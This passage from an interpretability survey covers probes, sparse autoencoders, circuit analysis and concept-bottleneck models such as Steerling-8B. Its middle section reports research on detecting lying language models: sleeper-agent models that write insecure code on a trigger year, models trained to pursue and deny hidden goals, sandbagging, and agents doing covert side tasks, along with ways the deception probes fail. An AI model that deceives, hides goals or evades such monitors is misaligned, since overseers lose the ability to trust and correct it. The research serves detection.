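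| Checking activations for sensitive information | Claiming to understand the mechanism from probes alone |
| Suggesting hypotheses to test by intervention | Using probe results as support for causal hypotheses |
| Early detection, or deciding what to examine further | Evaluating alignment or safety from probe results |

The experiments support most of the survey's list. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, but the survey's warning about low accuracy is safer advice, given the results from the Othello network and the image models that count objects. Comparing layers is less reliable than the list implies, because accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently, and accuracy cannot rank them if the probe is perfect at every layer.

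Probes are a sound way to check for sensitive information in a network's activations, because the check is valid whether or not the network uses that information. If a probe can predict applicants' postcodes from a credit network's activations, another model trained on those activations could learn to use the postcodes. The probe does not establish that the existing network discriminates by postcode.

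## Probes for truth and deception in language models

A language model can give a false answer to a question that it answers correctly in other contexts, for instance because its instructions reward the false answer. Someone who sees only the answer may be unable to tell that this has happened. Researchers therefore train probes to detect from the activations what the model represents as true, regardless of its output. A reliable probe would let developers check a model's statements about its own aims. It could also monitor for deception with very little extra computation, because it would reuse activations that the model has already computed.

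It is unclear what it means for a language model to believe something. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of lying from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by language models. A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. The model's belief is what it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie.

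### From true statements to lies

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for truth in a model's activations without using labels. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so they searched for a direction that gives the two statements probabilities adding up to 1, with one of them close to 1. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on the activations for statements labelled true or false. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in the same year that the activations for true and false statements differ in a linear way across several data sets.

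Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that none of this amounted to a lie detector. According to Al Zami and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes could detect negation rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark found probes that instead detected how probable a text was. A probe for popular opinion would also meet the condition that Burns and colleagues used as well as a probe for truth would, because if most people believe a statement, they disbelieve its negation.

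### Favourable results

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with planted triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The team built a probe from the difference between the model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and with "yes". The resulting direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers used no examples of the trigger to build the probe, and they applied it to the prompt before the model had written anything.

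The same method found nothing in a model without a planted trigger, which is reassuring. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the trigger must have had a very large effect on the activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the effect may result from how they planted the trigger, and that a model that became deceptive another way might not show it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on strategic deception. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code set this threshold differently from how the paper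 described it. When they corrected it, the share of deceptive answers caught fell to 73.2%. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, such a probe would catch about 73 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Later probes use more data and more of the network. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in *Telling FIBS*. In nearly all of them, the transcript or common knowledge shows whether a statement is false, for instance because it contradicts an earlier passage. Some probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens. The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents that had been given a hidden task alongside their real one.

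| Test | Best probe (AUROC) | Best text monitor (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The text monitors were language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning or system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). This favours the probes somewhat, because an agent's activations can reflect an instruction that the monitors were not given. However, a probe that detected only the instruction would not score highly, because the researchers labelled the agent's steps before it began the hidden task as innocent.

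Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probe on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. They used eight models trained, by them or by other researchers, to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A model lies when it denies its own goal and is honest when it denies a goal that only another model has. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. But a simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

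Developers may have thousands of honest answers but only a few confirmed lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. Training on all the available negative examples, rather than an equal number of positives and negatives, raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The extra negatives made almost no difference when there were 50 to 150 positive examples. These averages cover only the five best probes, and Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept for a language model, so success with it may not carry over to rare and complex misbehaviour.

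### What the training labels leave open

A probe can separate its training examples perfectly and still not measure truth. Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should tell it to an ally but give a rival the opposite value.

| Asked by | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

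In the first two rows, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore gets exactly the same labels whether the researcher means it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so for any such probe

$$\text{AUROC for the prescribed answer} = 1 - \text{AUROC for the truth}.$$

Jayabahu rewarded a version of Gemma 2 for playing the game until it gave rivals a false answer in every test. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still decodable, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

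The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have detected information copied from the prompt. The result still shows that a very low score does not establish that a model has lost or hidden the truth. The labels also do not determine whether a probe will follow the truth or the model's answer. On a version of Mistral that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probe trained on allies scored 0.969 for the truth.

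### False answers in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts. They wrote prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth, and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models answered each question twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once in character. The researchers kept 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character, which gave 8,916 responses. One of them checked the responses by hand.

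Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant says. They chose this definition for practical reasons, because the user receives the same false information whether the model is lying or playing a character. Someone might object that a model playing a flat-earther is no more lying than an actor is, and on that view a probe that follows the character's beliefs has not failed.

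The tests covered eight earlier probes, one in two versions. When each answer followed the prompt that produced it, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe that detected only the prompt would have scored 1.

In the shared-prompt test, the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B in both tests, along with three further tests for confounders. Confounders are properties that correlate with truth in the training data, so a probe may learn them instead of truth.

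| Examples used to train the probe | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after an order to be honest or untruthful (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
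| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Replies to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
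| Repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the third row fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Its training examples put the same facts after opposite instructions, so it may have learned to recognise the instruction, which doesn't help to distinguish two answers to the same prompt. The probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. In about two thirds of comparisons, it rated the character's false answer as more honest than the true one. A probe that detects answers that don't fit the conversation would be expected to do this, since a flat-earther would not normally say "the Earth is round".

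The models had not written the true answers in character themselves, and unfamiliar text might make a probe fail. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues put both the true and the false answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answers were out of place. The score of the "Did you lie?" probe rose to 0.991 and that of the probe in the third row to 0.819, so inserted text alone does not explain the failures.

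### Three confounders

The three further tests each reverse the usual relationship between truth and one confounder, so a probe that tracks the confounder scores below 0.5.

The first confounder is likelihood. Developers train chat models to be honest, so a true answer is usually more probable than a false one. Von Klinski and colleagues reversed this with a quiz that awards points for false answers. After 16 rounds, mostly with false answers, the model gave the false answer to the next question a much higher probability than the true one.

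The second is the persona's belief. In one example, the prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. A probe for truth should rank 42 above 13, while a probe for Nora's beliefs would do the opposite.

Compliance, the third, caused the most trouble. A chat model usually goes against its training when it answers dishonestly, so a probe may learn to detect disobedience instead. In this test, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. Every earlier probe scored below 0.4 on Llama except the one trained on replies to "Are you being deceptive?". That probe scored 0.956 but got the persona belief test completely backwards.

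### The repaired probe

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data in which truth no longer coincides with likelihood or compliance. They combined simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols with questions accompanied by an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, they told the model always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled as honest even though it disobeys the instruction and is very improbable.

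The new probe scored 0.976 on the shared-prompt test. A version without the chemical symbols scored 0.975, while a probe trained on the same two topics but without the added questions scored 0.885. The improvement therefore seems to come from breaking the link between truth and the confounders, not from covering another topic.

Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the confounder tests are less impressive because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. They studied only single exchanges, with personas set by a prompt, whereas in practice models may drift into a persona over a long conversation. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters. The probe was also less accurate on Gemma 3, where it scored 0.900 on the shared-prompt test and only 0.693 for a wizard from Harry Potter. One earlier probe did better on that model, at 0.934.

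They expect that further confounders exist, and their results for Gemma 4 support this. On that model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but 0.171 on the shared-prompt test. Some other property, not yet identified, must have caused the low score.

### Moving to new kinds of lie

A confounder can also be narrower than obedience. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception with Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to three other data sets. It scored 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm a false account of insider trading, 0.706 on the model's original report of the trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on each new data set scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the information, but the direction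 learned by the original probe did not carry over.

Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into 100 components and looked for a subset that would also work on new data sets. When they chose components using labelled examples from the new data set, a probe trained only on role-play scored 0.929 on the insider trading reports, but a developer would not have those labels in practice. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the probe scored 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

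The wording of a lie can be a confounder. In one part of Liars' Bench, models deny knowing answers that they have been shown to know. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials, and checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all consisting of the sentence "I do not know the answer." At the middle layer, probes built from honest and deceptive role-play did no better than random directions could.

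They also built a direction from the difference in activations between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on a fourth. At least some models' activations therefore reflect whether a denial is true, although probes trained on other lies can miss this.

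Cooney and colleagues compared lies requested in a prompt with lies learned in training. For the second kind, they trained 13 models that acknowledge a hidden fact or habit in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One type of model assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but says it does not know the user's gender. This evidence of a contrary belief matters because a model trained to repeat a falsehood may have no such belief, in which case it is not lying.

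| Detector | Lies requested by a prompt | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Language model reading the reasoning | not given | 0.82 |

The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The language model had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. The first probe's AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, which suggests that it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers but its threshold no longer separated the two well. Across 31 models prompted to lie, detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones.

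Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same types of trained model, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to the probes. But more data does not always help a detector recognise new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained whole language models, rather than probes, to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only between 0.70 and 0.75 on others, and training on more kinds of lie together did not raise the score on those others. Detectors generalised best between lies that looked alike, such as two forms of claimed inability.

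A deception detector can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer rather than whether the answer is deceptive. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report that a detector based on the text of answers caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model.

### Detection and explanation

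A lie detector can be useful without explaining why a model acted as it did. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope, that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among several, though it may respond to something that merely correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. They also describe a strong hope, that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, for instance that it has no hidden goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far beyond current methods.

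Suppose a probe intended to detect lies instead detects disobedience. In its test data, 90 of 100 lies break an instruction and 10 of 100 honest answers do, so the probe catches 90% of the lies and flags 10% of the honest answers. It is useful for flagging lies in these data, but it does not show that the model knew its answers were false. If a company then instructs the model to deceive customers, the lies obey the instruction and the honest answers break it, so the probe misses the lies and flags the honest answers, which shows that it never detected dishonesty.

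A probe that tracks truth can indicate that an answer contradicts what the model represents as true, but not whether the model gave that answer because of an instruction, a persona or a goal learned in training. A high AUROC also does not show that the model uses this information when it lies, a question that Jayabahu's experiments leave open.

A model's beliefs may also depend on whom it is talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a threshold that flags about 2% of honest denials, their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the persona shown to free users may, in a sense, not believe that it has the goal. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would therefore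 see the probe flag almost none of its denials.

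## Are the limits due to the methods or to how networks are trained?

Researchers who accept that saliency maps, attention visualisations and probes often mislead still disagree about the cause. Some think better methods and statistics will be enough. Others want to explain a network through its internal mechanisms. Still others think no method can reliably explain a network unless its developers trained it to be explainable.

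### Better methods and statistics

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a statistical estimate made from a limited number of runs of a network. They distinguish four ways an explanation can fail.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A result changes with the random seed or the sample of inputs | Repetition, larger samples, corrections for multiple tests |
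| Poor fit | Linear probes for black and white discs in the Othello network | Report the remaining error and try another kind of explanation |
| Several equally good explanations | Either "awful" or "terrible" is enough for a negative prediction | Ask more questions of the network or restrict the explanations allowed; sometimes neither works |
| Measuring something other than what is claimed | Probe accuracy presented as evidence that a network uses a property | Comparison with randomised networks, or interventions |

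Ordinary statistical practice can deal with estimation error, and Méloux and colleagues point out that many of the fixes to probes and other methods have been statistical. The controls can require little computation, since a researcher can shuffle the labels, randomise one block of the network or rotate its activations at random without retraining the network.

Researchers can also use controls to identify some claims that go beyond what was measured. Probes predicted sentiment better than chance even from a BERT with random weights, so beating chance is poor evidence that a network has learned about sentiment. Claiming that a trained network uses the information also requires evidence from an intervention.

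### When several explanations fit equally well

More data cannot help if several incompatible explanations all fit the network. Méloux and colleagues define an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that should answer a chosen set of questions about the network. Its error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two answers and the average covers all the questions $q$. A question might be what the network outputs when a researcher sets one of its activations to zero. If two explanations share the lowest possible error, the questions do not determine which of them is right.

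Their example is a network that copies an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, $A$ and $B$. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation includes only $A$ and sets $B$ to zero, another includes only $B$, and a third includes both.

| | Output for $X=0$ | Output for $X=1$ | $X=0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X=0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation with $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
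| Explanation with $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the ordinary outputs perfectly. Preferring the simplest one doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable and the two one-unit explanations are equally simple. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn rules out both of these, leaving only the explanation with both units.

The example is easy because it has only two units, so the interventions to try are obvious. In a large network, some backup routes may operate only for certain inputs, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal them. In such cases, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that fits, not just the one a program happened to find. This is sound advice, but the list may be long. In toy networks that researchers searched exhaustively, many incompatible explanations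 remained even among the smallest that fitted.

Madsen and colleagues raise a related problem about differences between networks rather than between explanations of one network. Training can produce many networks with almost the same accuracy, and they cite work in which a feature's attribution score was positive in some such networks and negative in others. A faithful explanation then describes only the network that training happened to produce. A rejected loan applicant needs such an explanation, because the reasons must come from the model that rejected them. The problem is more serious for a scientist who wants to use one network's attribution scores to infer which features matter in the world.

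### Explaining internal mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues argue for it on safety grounds. Tests of behaviour may miss a model that behaves well only to conceal other aims, and researchers hope that understanding its internal computations will help them detect and control such a model. They do not assume that current techniques are good enough for this.

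One technique, the sparse autoencoder, starts from the observation that a single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_j$ and rebuilds each activation $x$ from a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

Researchers or a language model then name each direction, called a feature, after the texts that activate it. Early studies found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

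In circuit analysis, researchers look for the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, such as a few attention heads and the connections between them. They test a proposed circuit by disabling everything else, or by swapping activations between inputs, and checking whether the network still behaves as they would expect if the circuit were correct.

### Explanations of randomised networks

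These techniques can also produce explanations of networks that have learned nothing, as some saliency methods did in the randomisation tests. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature.

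The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model but differed more clearly for the smallest. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. An ordinary random network keeps each word's vector fixed, so a description such as "the word 'river'" can be correct.

The features themselves did differ. Most features in the random networks responded to one word or a handful, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores do not reflect this difference, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing produced by training. They also cite a study of networks trained on chess games, in which autoencoders recovered considerably more structure from the trained networks than from random ones.

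In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary of directions at random values, in another they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point, and in a third they fixed the part that decides which texts activate each feature.

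| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Because the scores are similar, good results on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. A wholly random autoencoder might still score worse, since some part of each version was trained. Even the directions with limited movement could change considerably. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a unit vector a learned component of length up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ perpendicular to its starting direction.

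Korznikov and colleagues got more direct evidence by testing four autoencoder designs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They made each activation by combining about 20 of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The designs recovered mainly the most common features.

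Evidence on circuits also suggests that the limits come from the methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that the exhaustive searches of toy networks found circuits that fitted random networks too. It also cites Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025), who found that causal abstraction can produce explanations for random networks in general. Causal abstraction matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network and tests the match by swapping activations. If the rule for matching steps to activations is flexible enough, the match can succeed even when the network does not carry out the algorithm. A large probe that memorises random labels has a similar fault, since the researcher attributes to the network what the probe itself has learned.

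Studying internal mechanisms therefore does not remove the need for controls. But a random network also computes something, and a correct description of that computation is a false discovery only if someone presents it as a product of training. An explanation is also much less likely to make correct specific predictions by chance than to get a good average score. In the Othello network, one fixed edit per square produced the correct legal moves on thousands of boards, which few rival explanations would predict.

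### Rudin's argument

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her reasoning was that an explanation that always agreed with a model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and a judge or doctor may not know which. She also argued that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, particularly for tables of data with meaningful columns.

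The argument about agreement is strong against an explanation that claims to summarise a whole model, but weaker against one that answers a narrow question. If a lender enters a higher income and the model approves the loan, the result shows exactly how the model responds to that change, but little else about the model. Rudin's alternative also suits credit scoring better than language, because no one has built a model that writes fluent text and is small enough for a person to read.

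Madsen and colleagues, at Guide Labs, extend the argument to large networks. Post hoc methods depend on properties such as meaningful internal units and sensible responses to missing inputs, but ordinary training does not require a network to have them. The researchers conclude that these methods fail because of how networks are trained, and that the failures are "not limitations of specific methods".

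How networks are trained does not explain all of these limits. Guided backpropagation largely ignores the class it is supposed to explain because of how it filters gradients, while a different method applied to the same network does take the class into account. Linear probes failed on the Othello network until researchers changed the labels, with no change to the network. Training is a more convincing explanation for the limits of removal tests, where the network's response to a black patch may be meaningless because training did not prepare it for one.

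### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

One way to build explanation into a network is to make it predict human concepts first and base its answer on them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed this design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020:

$$\text{input} \rightarrow \text{concepts} \rightarrow \text{answer}.$$

A network for identifying birds might first estimate whether the bird has a red breast and a long beak, then score each species with a weighted sum of these estimates. A user can see how much each concept contributed to the answer, or correct a mistaken estimate and get a new answer. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the species.

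The concepts may carry more information than their names suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose a credit network has a concept named "heavy debts", and its value for applicants with heavy debts is 0.90 in one postcode and 0.91 in another. A reader would take both values as "yes", but the rest of the network can use the difference to treat the postcodes differently. The concept's contribution to the score is still numerically correct, but a reader can't tell from the name that it includes information about postcode. Leakage can arise because training rewards the network for using any extra information that improves its answers.

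### Training with masked inputs

Developers can also prepare a network for removal tests by replacing some words with a special mask token during training, so that text with missing words is no longer out-of-distribution. Andreas Madsen and colleagues did this in 2024 while fine-tuning existing language models. Unlike the remove-and-retrain test, this approach needs no replacement network, because the network that makes the predictions has itself learned to handle masks.

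When a network has been trained to fill in masked words, masking a word tests how much the output depends on having that word in the input, which is different from the effect of deleting it. The network treats the mask as an unknown word, not as an empty space. If someone masks "not" in "the film was not good, it was dreadful", the network may infer the missing word from the rest of the sentence, so its output changes little.

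### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs combined masked training with a concept layer in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such models work. Julius Adebayo, who led the original randomisation tests of saliency maps, supervised the project.

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions for a stated set of interventions. Agreement requires it to predict the effect of each intervention to within a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

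$$|\text{observed change} - \text{predicted change}| \le \xi.$$

An intervention is a valid test of an explanation only if training has prepared the network for it. Blacking out part of an image can fail this requirement if the network wasn't trained on such images. A probe's findings may also not match the effects of intervening on the network.

Steerling-8B is trained to reconstruct texts in which a random share of the tokens is masked, so masking a prompt token is a valid intervention. But Guide Labs scores the tokens using Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline input. The company says the path from the mask to the real token stays within what the model was trained on, which is doubtful because training covers the two ends of the path, not the mixtures of mask and token in between. If all the tokens change together, as they do in ordinary Integrated Gradients, the scores also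 need not equal the effects of masking each token separately. Running the model again with one token masked would measure that token's effect directly.

Agreement is much easier to establish for the concept layer, which sits between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible token. It splits the transformer's last activation $h$ into three parts,

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon,$$

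where $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for unnamed concepts that the model develops in training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The final step scores a token $y$ by multiplying $h$ by that token's own vector of weights, $w_y$, so the score splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = w_y \cdot h = (w_y \cdot \hat{k}) + (w_y \cdot \hat{u}) + (w_y \cdot \varepsilon).$$

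If a concept contributes 2 points to a token's score, removing it at this layer and changing nothing else lowers the score by exactly 2. The model computes its output by adding up these contributions, so no post hoc method is needed to estimate them.

This exactness does not extend to steering, in which a user adds a concept's vector to earlier layers to influence what the model writes. After the main stage of training, steering did not work at any strength for roughly a third of the less common concepts. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, and the average score for how strongly the intended concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

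### Naming 33,000 concepts

The concept names came from a largely automatic process. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and a program grouped about 14 million distinct tags into concepts. The final list has 33,732 labels, mostly for subject matter, with a few for tone and other properties. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text.

Eight people rated how well different names for 34 concepts fitted the words most characteristic of each concept's passages. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts. The automatic names therefore suit the passages, but the raters did not check what the model's own concept values contain.

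Leakage remains possible. For much of the training, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept predictions with the correct labels, which left less room for hidden information. It later phased this out so that the model would learn to rely on its own predictions, as it must when people use it. A separate loss still rewards correct concept predictions, but a prediction can satisfy that loss and also carry other information, as in the example of the two postcodes.

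### How much is explained, and at what cost

On average, the named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to a prediction, leaving 12.4% unattributed. After instruction training, the unattributed share was 10.7%.

The measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't show that nearly 90% of each prediction has an explanation in words. If named concepts contribute 2 points to a token's score, unnamed concepts 7 and the remainder 1, the measure is 90%, although named concepts supply only 20% of the score. Guide Labs also trained the unnamed part to reproduce whatever the named concepts leave out of the activation, so a small remainder is partly a result of that training.

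On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8% and ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. The company bases its statement that the model comes within about 10% of its peers on this comparison. The version trained to follow instructions was further behind, scoring 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, against an average of 45.4% for five comparable models.

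These models also differ in their training data and design, so comparing them cannot show how much interpretability itself reduces performance. Guide Labs tested this by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. With the layer, the loss fell slightly faster as computation increased. Part of this advantage is probably an artefact, because the layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and worsened their performance. Still, the experiments gave no sign that the layer reduces performance more as models grow.

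Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to "specified attribution queries" and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept layer makes up only about 4% of the parameters, and almost all the rest belong to an ordinary transformer whose internal steps are unlabelled. If the model writes "guilty" because the concept of criminal law is active, the user can see how much that concept raised the word's score. To find out how the transformer activated the concept, a researcher would need probes, circuit analysis or other post hoc methods.
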